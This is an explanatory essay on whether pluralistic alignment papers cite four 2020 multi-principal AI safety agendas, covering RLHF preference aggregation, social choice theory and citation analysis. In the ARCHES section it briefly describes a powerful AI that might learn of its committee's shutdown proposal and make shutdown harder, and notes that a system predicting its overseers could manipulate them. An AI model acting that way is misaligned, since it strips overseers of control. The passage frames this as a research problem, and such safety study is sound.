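# Do Pluralistic Alignment Papers Cite the Multi-Principal Safety Agendas of 2020?

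## What did the 2020 documents say about one AI serving many people?

Pluralistic alignment is AI research that tries to build systems able to serve people with differing values, instead of serving one averaged preference. Most of this work concerns language models and dates from 2023 or later. But in 2020 a few researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) had already asked how one AI system should act for many people who disagree. The later papers' reference lists partly show whether their researchers built on the 2020 work or came to the same problem on their own, but recognizing its influence requires knowing what it contained.

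The multi-principal safety agendas of 2020 consist of four documents. A "principal" is a person on whose behalf an AI system acts, and "multi-principal" means that there are several. In June, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) laid out 29 research directions, five of which concern several people handing a task to one AI system. In July, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) modelled a robot that works for several people at once. In December, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed the model further in a paper with the same main title, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a new field of research on cooperation among people and machines.

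### How a language model learns from many people

Critch and Krueger describe alignment as the problem of making an AI system behave in accordance with the values of someone else, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The best-known method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how good people would find an answer and score it accordingly. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

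A little arithmetic shows where disagreement goes in this process. A standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals $e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$, where $r$ is the score. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 prefer A and 40 prefer B. The best-fitting scores then put A ahead by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. The same gap would appear if all 100 people slightly preferred A and clicked on B by mistake 40 percent of the time, so the score alone cannot separate a divided public from a careless one. And a language model that developers push hard toward high scores will give answer A to everyone, including the 40 who wanted B. (Developers normally also penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point, which softens this effect without removing it.)

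Preference aggregation means turning many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Developers who pool everyone's comparisons into one reward model have picked an aggregation rule, whether or not they thought of it that way.

Social choice theory is the study of such rules, and it is much older than AI. Its classic problem can arise with only three voters. One ranks the options A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; the last ranks them C, A, B. Two voters out of three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so giving each option a single score cannot reproduce them. Kenneth Arrow generalized the problem in 1951 by proving that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that, apart from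 some trivial exceptions, every voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting a preference. A rule under which nobody ever gains that way is called strategy-proof.

"Pluralistic alignment" became the name for deliberate efforts to handle one AI serving many people. Such a system can lay out several reasonable answers, adapt to the person asking, or give different answers about as often as people hold them.

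### ARCHES: delegation and human survival

Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already took some interest in the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, and aimed to show them how they might steer ordinary technical work to lower that risk. They say they are not trying to prove extinction likely, and they do not rank their 29 directions. Their central concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning technology whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. They treat disagreement among people as one part of the problem of human survival, whereas the later literature on language models usually starts from the complaint that a chatbot reflects some people's views better than others'.

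The 2020 documents describe every relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which one or more people hand a task to one or more systems. They classify cases by the number of people and the number of systems, in that order.

| Type of delegation | Humans | AI systems | Research directions | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | one | one | 1–12 | 25 |
| Single/multi | one | several | 13–20 | 18 |
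| Multi/single | several | one | 21–25 | 8 |
| Multi/multi | several | several | 26–29 | 8 |

A "single human" here can be a company or government if it is unified enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. The text leaves open how to tell when an institution is that unified.

The multi/single chapter, the one that matches the later problem, takes up about eight of the roughly one hundred pages before the references. That slightly understates how much of the document is relevant, because Critch and Krueger discuss each topic under the earliest heading where it applies. Preference learning (getting a system to infer what someone wants) is therefore in the single/single chapter, as Direction 6, and the multi/single chapter covers only problems that arise once there is a second person. The seven pages just before it set out goals for systems with several stakeholders, such as making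 joint oversight easier and giving rival developers a share of control so that they have less reason to race each other.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES) argues that once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, more people and more systems will become involved, a claim it calls the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree over what to do with the system, since they might never have discussed success in detail. The owners can also make money by selling copies, and competing groups will try to replicate the system. Research that solves only the one-person case could therefore lead quickly to a world with many people and many systems that nobody has studied together. ARCHES does not claim to know how badly this would go. It contrasts the Montreal Protocol, under which countries agreed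 to ban ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after the scientific discovery, with the 2010 "flash crash", in which competing trading algorithms sent the stock market into sudden turmoil. It concludes only that it would be wise to work on the technical problems beforehand.

Critch and Krueger also explain why they organised everything around delegation when the field's usual word was alignment. It may be reasonably clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but they find it "considerably less clear" what it means with several. They therefore concentrate on misalignment. People who disagree about nearly everything can still agree that an uninhabitable Earth would be bad, so a system that would bring one about counts as misaligned in anyone's view. They deliberately stay out of the debate over what it would mean to benefit humanity as a whole, on the grounds that individual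 preferences are ill-defined, changeable and in conflict. Pluralistic alignment researchers took up much of what Critch and Krueger had set aside.

### The five multi/single directions

Direction 21 is privacy for operating committees. Critch and Krueger imagine a committee that oversees a powerful and socially capable AI system. One member suspects the system should be shut down but hesitates to propose it, because the system might learn of the proposal and make shutdown harder. Besides ordinary security measures, they suggest constraining the system so that its behaviour does not depend on the committee's private discussions, even if it sees them. They would borrow the mathematics from research on algorithmic discrimination, which also aims to stop a system from acting on information it has.

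Direction 22 in ARCHES, modeling human committee deliberation, works in the opposite direction, as ARCHES admits. The system should predict what the committee would decide after a much longer meeting, and use that to fill the gaps in its instructions. A designer would assume that committee members behave like the agents in an existing model of group interaction, fit that model to the committee's observed behaviour, and then use it for prediction. The obvious danger is that a system able to predict a committee is also better placed to manipulate it.

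Direction 23, moderating human belief disagreements, covers disputes about matters of fact. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two perfect reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot hold different conclusions once each one's conclusion is common knowledge between them. Scott Aaronson later gave a procedure by which two such reasoners come within a margin $\varepsilon$ of each other after exchanging about $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits of information, or on the order of 100 bits for a margin of 0.1. Real committees don't meet these conditions, and Critch and Krueger warn that a service that pushes too hard for agreement could leave an institution sharing a delusion.

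Direction 24, resolving planning disagreements, is for cases where discussion has failed and the parties still need a plan that all of them can accept. It comes closest to what RLHF researchers would later worry about. On conflicting values, though, Critch and Krueger offer a single sentence: perhaps the system could weight its models of the different people's reward functions, an idea for which they cite the economist John Harsanyi. In symbols, it would choose the plan that maximises

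$$w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + \dots + w_NR_N,$$

where $R_i$ is how much person $i$ values the plan and $w_i$ is the weight that person gets. They do not discuss who should set the weights, which is where most of the political difficulty lies. They have more to offer on conflicting beliefs, where they cite an earlier result by Critch and Stuart Russell. It gives the conditions under which a plan is Pareto optimal in the stakeholders' own eyes, so that no alternative looks better to one of them without looking worse to another, each judging by his or her own beliefs. They also raise the matter of honesty. Stakeholders should not come to regret telling the system what they think, just as honest bidders in some kinds of auction have no reason to regret their bids.

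The last of the five, Direction 25, is shareable execution control, which concerns who can make the system run or stop. A simple example is a program that starts only after several people have typed in their passwords. A more ambitious version would split a trained system into components that different parties hold. Shutdown could require everyone's consent or just one stakeholder's decision, but the system would not be worth sharing if the partners shut it down too often.

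The stakeholders in these scenarios are mostly committee members, companies and states. They are few, know who the others are, and have some bargaining power. The people whose comparisons feed a reward model are usually paid workers who never meet and have no say in how developers combine their judgments. Someone who consulted ARCHES about RLHF in 2023 would have found the right name for the problem but relatively little about the version involving these workers.

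Even so, Critch and Krueger had noticed the gap. Their review of earlier safety agendas describes a 2018 proposal by Jan Leike and colleagues to learn a reward function from human feedback and then optimise it with reinforcement learning, which is essentially RLHF. They remark that its research directions do not directly address systems serving multiple stakeholders, and they say the same of three other agendas from 2014 and 2016. They do not develop the remark about reward modelling, which appears in the chapter on further reading, or connect it to the sentence about weights in Direction 24.

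### Open Problems in Cooperative AI: several agents, each with its own preferences

Dafoe and colleagues wrote their agenda for a workshop at NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference. They define Cooperative AI as research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argue for a new field partly because, in their view, AI researchers had spent too much effort on games of pure rivalry such as chess, go and two-player poker, where cooperation is impossible. To support this, they counted citations and found that around 10 to 15 percent of references to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to studies of purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 percent in economics papers.

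They organise the field around four capabilities and introduce each with a small game.

Understanding is the ability to take into account what others believe, want and will do. For example, two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. One strictly prefers problem C, and the other is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If the second researcher does not know the first's preference and guesses wrong, both lose, even though their interests do not conflict.

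Even agents who understand each other may need to communicate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting the stag together, but each does badly hunting it alone, and both can settle for hares. Each may know this and still not know what the other will do. One hunter can solve the problem by announcing "stag", because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by following through.

Commitment deals with problems that communication cannot solve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Dafoe and colleagues set it up, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other does best by cooperating.

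Institutions are the rules and norms that change the game, for instance by making the players meet again so that betrayal now has consequences later. The term covers driving conventions, reputation scores on shopping sites, auctions and voting systems.

In all of these games, each player has its own preferences and acts for itself, and no single system serves both players. Dafoe and colleagues make the same division when they distinguish cooperative AI from alignment. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, in which one human has priority over one machine. Cooperative AI is mainly about the "horizontal" problem among two or more principals whose preferences all count. It takes those preferences as given, so learning what people want, which is the purpose of a reward model, falls largely outside it. They typically picture two people, each with a loyal AI assistant, and the two assistants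 negotiating.

Dafoe and colleagues discuss a single system that combines many people's preferences only briefly, mainly in six paragraphs on centralised institutions in a body of roughly 33 pages. They explain social choice theory, summarise Arrow's theorem, and cover fair division and the design of rules that reward honesty. They ask whether the traditional axioms are still the right ones when the group contains both humans and machines, and whether researchers could combine axioms with methods that learn from data. They also mention Polis, an online platform that models people's preferences partly from opinions they write in ordinary language, which is probably the nearest thing in the document to later work on language models.

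The agenda also covers preference learning, the other half of the later problem. Dafoe and colleagues cite research that trains systems on people's pairwise comparisons, including the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues that RLHF largely grew out of. But they treat it as a way for a machine to understand a person, and discuss social choice some ten pages later, under institutions. They write that the interplay of understanding, communication and social choice "deserves further exploration", which a generous reader could call a forecast of the social choice work on RLHF, though a very general one.

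### The assistance game papers

The other two documents are short workshop papers from the University of California, Berkeley, and they are the only ones of the four that state the problem formally and prove theorems about it. Arnaud Fickinger, Simon Zhuang, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell wrote the July paper, and Andrew Critch of ARCHES joined them for the December one. An assistance game is a model in which an AI system helps a human whose goals it must infer from the human's behaviour. With one human, both sides want the same outcome, so the human has every reason to teach honestly. Fickinger and colleagues put $N$ humans in the game, each with a private reward function $R_i$ that the system cannot see, and ask the system to maximise some combination $W(R_1,\dots,R_N)$. The combination might be the sum of everyone's rewards (the utilitarian choice) or the reward of whoever does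 worst (the egalitarian one). Because no human's goal then matches the system's exactly, a person may gain by exaggerating a preference. Both papers apply Gibbard's theorems to this setting and then look for a way around them by making people lose some reward when they demonstrate preferences they do not hold.

### What would count as a trace of these documents?

Even in 2020, the four documents rarely cited one another. Dafoe and colleagues mention ARCHES once, in a footnote, as a recent agenda from the AI safety community that partly emphasises cooperation, but their argument does not depend on it. Neither assistance game paper cites ARCHES, although Critch co-wrote both ARCHES and the December paper. The December paper does not cite the July one either, although it largely repeats that paper's introduction. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a researcher did not know a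 work.

Much of what the four contain is also older than 2020. Arrow's and Gibbard's theorems, Harsanyi's weighted sum and the auctions that reward honesty all came from economics, philosophy and political theory decades earlier, and anyone who opens a textbook on social choice will meet them. Finding them in a later paper on RLHF tells us next to nothing about a debt to AI safety. The following features are more particular:

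- ARCHES has the vocabulary of delegation, with "multi/single" for several humans and one AI system, as well as "prepotent AI" and the multiplicity thesis. Its characteristic problem is a committee that must understand, instruct and if necessary stop a powerful system, and it treats shared control as a way to avoid development races. It contains no new theorem or experiment.
- *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* has the name of the field, the four capabilities, and the contrast between vertical and horizontal coordination.
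- The July assistance game paper has the term "multi-principal assistance game" and the problem of one robot learning from several people who may mislead it. Its particular setting is a robot that people take turns to operate, so that they vote by doing something with consequences for themselves.
- The December paper has the "collegial" mechanism, in which people earn enough of their reward through their own work that pretending stops being worthwhile. It also has a fast procedure for computing how one person can best mislead a system that learns from several.

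## How can a reference list show influence, and when does it mislead?

If a researcher drew on one of these four documents in 2023 or later, the reference list is the natural place to look for evidence of it. Checking for a title is easy, but interpreting its presence or absence is much harder, and people who study citation have argued about how to do it since at least the 1970s.

### Tracing a document through a later paper

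The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the papers by subject and prominence, before looking at their references. Anyone who picks papers because they mention Stuart Russell has built the answer into the sample.
2. Read the whole reference list, including entries that only an appendix uses. Only a reader who has done this can say that a paper "does not cite" ARCHES.
3. Search the list for each 2020 document under every title and author it goes by.
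4. Find the sentence in the text that cites it.
5. Class the citation. A passing citation sits in a list or clause that an editor could delete without changing the argument. In a substantive one, the paper uses, extends or argues against what the document contains.
6. Note the version. Researchers post a preprint, revise it, and often post it again after peer review, and the references can change each time.

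Searching for these citations is fiddly. The July and December assistance game papers share a main title, first author and year, so both appear in running text as "Fickinger et al., 2020". Only the reference list separates them, where the December paper has the subtitle *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* and Critch as second author. For ARCHES, Critch and Krueger supply a reference that points to Critch's own website, so a search for the preprint number may miss the entry. The cooperative AI agenda is closely related to *Cooperative AI* (2021), a four-page comment by Dafoe and others in *Nature*. A paper that cites only the comment does not cite the 2020 agenda, but its writers evidently knew of the field, so the comment deserves a separate entry in the record.

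Reference lists also contain mistakes. Nicolaisen's review *Citation Analysis* describes a check of six medical journals in which almost a quarter of the references had at least one error, and about 8 percent of those errors were bad enough to stop a reader finding the article. Searching for surnames as well as titles should catch most of these. Some errors also suggest where a reference came from. A 1975 textbook got one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article, and 23 percent of the 148 later papers that cited both works repeated the wrong word. Their writers had probably copied the entry from the textbook, or from someone else who had.

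### One citation, coded

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when developers pool comparisons from people who want different things, the resulting reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the others. As a partial remedy, they propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer.

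Their related-work section ends with a sentence that gives three examples of earlier research connecting preference learning to economics: voting rules, incentive compatibility (making it in people's interest to be honest) and mechanism design (writing rules under which self-interested people still produce a good outcome). The citation for mechanism design is "Fickinger et al., 2020", which is the July paper according to the reference list. The list has a little over fifty entries and does not include ARCHES, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* or the December assistance game paper.

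The theorem, the method and the experiments would all stand without the clause about mechanism design, so this paper cites the July paper only in passing. It does not cite the other three, at least in the copy from April 2024.

That record doesn't show that Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers. The team certainly knew the July paper, and its influence may have been much larger than one clause suggests. But people also cite their own work partly because they remember it. The wording of the clause doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the abstract by Fickinger and colleagues already describes its idea as "a form of natural mechanism design", and a writer could take the label from there without reading further. A citation would have been more telling where Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people may misreport their preferences to steer the learned model, which is the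 central worry of the July paper. There they cite a 1998 article by Michael Dummett on manipulating the Borda count, a sensible choice because Dummett wrote about that exact voting rule and the July paper did not.

### Why not look up the totals?

Online databases count the papers that cite a given work, but their totals differ widely. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar as of May 2026, about 32 times the 6,466 in OpenAlex. Google Scholar tends to merge the preprint, conference and journal versions of a work, while OpenAlex keeps them as separate records, which splits the citations. OpenAlex also mainly counts citations from formally published literature.

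In a less extreme case, *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) matched 42,255 AI publications across OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar in October 2023. Excluding papers with no citations in OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar's counts were about 1.9 times higher on average, with a median of 1.4. Either Semantic Scholar is better at finding citations or it overcounts them, and the comparison does not show which.

The databases also cover different citing papers. *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (2020) pooled the citations to 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006 that six sources had found, 3,073,351 in all. Google Scholar had 88 percent of these citations, Microsoft Academic 60 percent and COCI, the smallest, 28 percent. OpenAlex is in effect a continuation of Microsoft Academic, according to *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to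 Web of Science and Scopus* (2024). Some analysts combine sources. For example, *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, uses whichever count is higher for each paper and treats the result as a lower bound.

The 2020 documents are preprints and workshop papers, for which citation counts are most likely to differ between databases, so a total for ARCHES would mean little without the name of the database and the date. Even an accurate total would mix papers on robotics, policy and philosophy with those on language models, and would count a passing mention the same as a chapter of argument. The lists of citing papers are more useful because they can include papers that a hand-picked sample missed. But they can't show how common it is to cite a document, because they include only papers that do.

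### Influences that never reach the list

The best-known attempt to measure missing citations is *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), by the biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts. They took 15 randomly selected papers on the history of genetics, a subject they said they knew well, and worked out from each paper's content which earlier works had influenced it. By their estimate, the 15 papers needed at least 719 references but had 216, or 30 percent, and individual papers ranged from zero to 64 percent. A decade later the MacRobertses wrote that this was typical of botany, zoology, sociology and the other fields they knew. In *Problems of citation analysis* (2010), a study of biogeography, they again concluded that most influence goes uncited. They added that authors cite some types of article and use others without citing them, so the gaps are not random.

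Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, replied in *Validation of Citation Analysis* (1997) that the couple had set up a straw man, since nobody sensible claims that a paper lists everything that shaped it. He also objected that they were relying on their own subjective judgment of what counts as a significant influence. He thought the better question was whether a paper cites most of the relevant articles that led up to it, which in a fast-moving field may mean only those from the last several years. Other defenders of citation analysis, including Small, and Nederhof and van Raan, conceded that any single reference list is unreliable but held that the gaps even out over enough papers.

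The averaging argument is of little use for tracing four documents through a modest number of papers, but Garfield's standard is more helpful. He expected a reference list to include a paper's immediate predecessors, so a 2023 paper need not cite Arrow's 1951 theorem but would be expected to cite a 2020 agenda on the same problem.

The MacRobertses' figure also gives a rough idea of how many papers must omit a citation before the omissions are good evidence against influence. Suppose that a paper indebted to ARCHES has a 30 percent chance of citing it. A single paper that doesn't cite it is then very weak evidence. If ten papers were all indebted, and each decided independently whether to cite it, the chance that none of them would is $0.7^{10}$, or just under 3 percent. Independence is doubtful, though, because researchers copy from each other's reference lists, as the misprinted textbook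 title showed. If the first few papers leave out a document, later ones may leave it out too.

### Citations that mark little influence

The opposite error is to treat every citation as a sign of influence. In 1975 Moravcsik and Murugesan sorted 706 references from 30 papers in theoretical high-energy physics and judged 41 percent of them perfunctory, meaning that the citing paper did not need them. The same year Chubin and Moitra applied their own categories to 43 physics papers and got 20 percent. In 1989 Cano asked engineers about the references in 42 of their own articles, and they judged 26 percent perfunctory. These shares probably differ as much because of the categories and the judges as because of the papers. Chubin and Moitra doubted that anyone could recover an author's motives from the text, and suggested asking the authors.

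Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, did that on a much larger scale. They asked people who had published papers in 2015 about two references each, and 9,380 people rated 17,154 references. A rating of 1 meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference, 2 that the reference affected a small part, such as a sentence or two in the discussion, and 5 that it motivated the whole project. Respondents gave 54 percent of the references a 1 or a 2. They had found roughly 42 percent of the references only after the early stage of the project, too late for most of those references to change much.

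A reference to well-known work is more likely to reflect major influence. In their statistical model, a reference with a single citation had a 6.2 percent chance of having had major influence, compared with 15.6 percent for one with 1,000 citations and 20.6 percent for one with 10,000. An obscure workshop paper in a reference list is therefore weaker evidence of influence than a famous paper. It is also unlikely to have been cited just to impress readers. Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation, with a slight lean toward the less eminent, contrary to some sociologists' argument that scientists cite mainly to impress by borrowing the authority of big names.

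The lower two ratings correspond fairly well to a passing citation, although the survey recorded what authors said had influenced them, while a coder sees only the citing sentence. The survey's main results also exclude self-citations, so they don't help with cases like Hadfield-Menell's. Nicolaisen objects to all such surveys because people are often partly unaware of why they found a source relevant.

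### Ideas too familiar to cite

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so well known that people use it without citing its source. For example, physicists writing on general relativity seldom cite Einstein's 1915 paper. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how common this is. They ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on the full text of physics papers. They used it to find phrases that each point to one discovery, and matched those phrases to the paper or papers that founded the topic. They counted a hidden citation when a paper used such a phrase but cited none of the founding papers.

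Across 343 topics, the founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as explicit ones. Meng and colleagues warn that the figures for single papers are provisional because their method works on topics. A bigger problem with applying the ratio elsewhere is that they studied successful papers, which averaged 434 explicit citations, compared with 1.4 for physics papers in general.

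Obliteration is thus a poor explanation for a missing citation to ARCHES. If "prepotent AI" or "multi-principal assistance game" had become too familiar to cite, the phrases would appear throughout the later papers without a source. However, for 78.8 percent of the founding papers in the study, the phrase that came to stand for the discovery appears in neither the title nor the abstract, which suggests that other people usually attached it afterwards. A later paper could in principle take an idea from the 2020 work but use only a newer name for it.

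Meng and colleagues also found that, in three of the four topics they examined closely, about 60 percent of hidden citations came with a reference to another publication that did cite the founding work, often a review or a textbook. This justifies checking the reference lists of the works a paper cites as well as its own. For instance, a pluralistic alignment paper that cites *Distributional Preference Learning* is two citations away from the July assistance game paper.

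Such a path is weak evidence of influence by itself. Meng and colleagues found that the share of two-step paths was negligible for references drawn at random from the whole preprint archive. But papers on RLHF cite one another heavily, so many pairs of them must be two steps apart whether or not one influenced the other. A two-step path starts to count as evidence when the middle paper passes on something specific to the 2020 agendas, such as the delegation vocabulary or the collegial mechanism.

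### Limits of reading by hand

Reading the reference lists and sentences by hand keeps the sample small. The papers were chosen for their subject and prominence, so a proportion calculated from them applies only to this sample. A less prominent paper may well discuss ARCHES at length.

A paper's reference list can change between versions. A reviewer's request can add a citation that the preprint lacked, and respondents to the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues rated the references they had found during peer review as the lowest in quality. A citation in the first preprint is better evidence of influence than one that appears only in the final version, but a reader who has only one version cannot tell which kind a citation is.

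Reference lists can also miss ideas that researchers picked up in conversation. The survey's respondents had learned of some references through colleagues and talks, and this was more common for highly cited works than for lightly cited ones. The MacRobertses thought the only way to know what influenced a piece of research was to go to the laboratory, stay close to the scientist and examine the notebooks, which nobody can now do for papers written in 2023.

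## Do pluralistic alignment papers cite the 2020 documents?

Later papers on pluralistic alignment often take their definitions from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML. None of the four 2020 documents is among its roughly 135 references. By contrast, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites three of the four.

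### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues object that RLHF fits a model to an average preference and so treats human variation as noise. They define three alternatives and use language models as the test case.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question at once. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. Researchers could find the window by surveying people, grouping similar responses and polling again to drop those with too little support. They could then count how many of the remaining answers a model gives. If they make the window too wide, the model could present a fringe view as one side of a balanced debate.

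A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests, such as that of a culture or a school of moral philosophy. Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels encourage stereotypes.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent of that population answers A, the model should answer A in about 60 of 100 runs. It will also repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them, unless developers filter them out.

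Sorensen and colleagues suspected that alignment training reduces distributional pluralism, and tested this on models from the LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 families. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions or please human raters. The multiple-choice questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion surveys, and from a 120-item personality questionnaire. For each question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter, averaged over five prompts. They then used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions match exactly, to measure how far these probabilities were from the human answers. For comparison, the American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart.

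The aligned version's answers were further from the human answers than the base version's in 23 of 24 comparisons. The distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger LLaMA 2 model, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. On the personality questionnaire, the distance rose from 0.29 to 0.56 for Gemma but fell from 0.60 to 0.44 for GPT-3, the one exception. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they could not confirm that the older model they used was the base of the newer one.

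The aligned models also concentrated their probability on fewer answers, which increases the distance even when the most likely answer stays the same. If 60 percent of people choose A, a base model at 55 percent and an aligned model at 95 percent both rank A first, but the aligned model is much further off. RLHF can't be the only cause, since two of the aligned LLaMA models had received only instruction training. The test covers mostly small models from 2024 and earlier, and picking a letter is quite different from discussing politics with a user.

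### How close this comes to ARCHES

None of the three kinds of pluralism fully addresses the problem in the multi/single chapter of ARCHES, where Critch and Krueger imagine a committee that has to settle on one plan. A steerable model can give each user a different answer, and an Overton-pluralistic model leaves the choice to the reader. A distributionally pluralistic model might recommend shutdown in 60 runs out of 100, which would be of little use to the committee.

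The closer match is what Sorensen and colleagues call a jury-pluralistic benchmark. Researchers choose a group of people, the jury, and each juror $j_i$ scores every answer $y$ to a request $x$. A welfare function $w$ then combines the scores into one number for the model to maximise:

$$w(x,y) = w(j_1(x,y), \dots, j_n(x,y)).$$

They suggest a family of welfare functions in which one parameter, $\alpha$, sets how much inequality matters. At $\alpha = 0$ the function is the ordinary average. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the scores multiplied together. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the function approaches the lowest score any juror gave. Suppose three jurors score one answer 9, 9 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 5. The averages are 6.3 and 5.7, so the first answer wins at $\alpha = 0$. The geometric means are 4.3 and 5.6 and the lowest scores are 1 and 5, so the second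 answer wins in the other two cases.

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the weighted sum from Direction 24 of ARCHES, with equal weights for everyone. It is even closer to the assistance game papers, where the choice is between a utilitarian and an egalitarian rule. If a reference list should include a paper's immediate predecessors, as Garfield thought, this one should have included the July assistance game paper.

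But the jury comes from a 2022 paper on "jury learning", whose first author, Mitchell Gordon, also co-wrote the roadmap. Sorensen and colleagues credit the welfare functions to a 2004 textbook by the economist Hervé Moulin and to a 2022 study that trained a language model to write statements on which people with different views could agree. The weaknesses they list for jury benchmarks include the amount of data needed, the tyranny of the majority and scores that may not be comparable between people. They do not list jurors who exaggerate to get their way, although honesty was a concern in ARCHES and the central one in the July paper. Both the sources and this omission suggest that they came to the problem through other work.

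A surname search finds both ARCHES authors, Critch and Krueger, in the reference list. Critch co-wrote a paper on teaching models shared human values, which Sorensen and colleagues cite for its dataset. Krueger co-wrote the 2018 reward-modelling proposal that ARCHES had criticised, which they cite for the definition of alignment. They also have an indirect link to the July paper through *Distributional Preference Learning*, which they cite for the claims that RLHF treats variation as noise and underweights outliers. Neither claim comes from the July paper.

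### The argument against adding preferences up

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which they split into four claims. The first two are that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences and that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The third is that an AI system aligned with one principal should satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system aligned with several principals should satisfy their combined preferences. The 2020 documents are relevant to the fourth claim.

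In their overview, they promise a critique of "naive preference aggregation as an approach to aligning AI with multiple human principals", citing the July assistance game paper. The next sentence refers to "increasing recognition that this approach is inadequate", with ARCHES as the first of three citations. When they turn to an alternative, they write that any vision of alignment should aim at "ensuring incentives for cooperation and minimizing the chances of conflict", citing ARCHES and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* together. They cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* again for the game theory their alternative would need.

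The first two citations fit loosely. Fickinger and colleagues were mainly worried about misreporting and were not committed to a plain sum. Critch and Krueger did doubt that alignment with several people had a clear meaning, but they suggested a weighted sum for conflicting values.

The main theoretical argument for aggregation is a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, chooses consistently enough to count as maximising some utility. Suppose also that all of them share the same factual beliefs, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever every person does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise several objections to using this as a goal for AI:

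- What people answer when asked is not the same as what is good for them, or good overall. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, and a sum of their answers would override the copyright holders, who arguably deserve a veto.
- Adding up utilities assumes that one person's gain is comparable with another's. That needs a moral justification which utility theory does not supply.
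- A single system that planned for everyone would face the problem economists raised against central planning, because it could not gather or process enough information.
- No developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, given its investors and the laws of its home country. The attempt would also concentrate power.

The last objection has the most in common with ARCHES, which discusses races between developers. It has little to do with the July paper because it is about the incentives of developers rather than those of the people whose preferences the system learns.

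Their alternative is contractualist, basing rules on what people would agree to on fair terms. Stakeholders would negotiate norms for each role an AI system plays, instead of aligning one powerful system with everyone's preferences. An assistant would serve its user within limits that protect other people, and a self-driving car would obey the rules of the road. People can agree on such norms even if they rank outcomes very differently, and self-interested companies could accept them because each company gains when the others comply.

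If people still fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow the norms people would hypothetically accept, or that each party could run its own system where it hardly affects outsiders. They admit that disagreement is dangerous when the effects on others are large, and hope that people will at least settle on minimal safety standards. ARCHES similarly concentrates on outcomes that everyone would reject. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is the weakest step, because somebody has to predict what people would accept, and that prediction depends on much the same uncertain knowledge of what they want.

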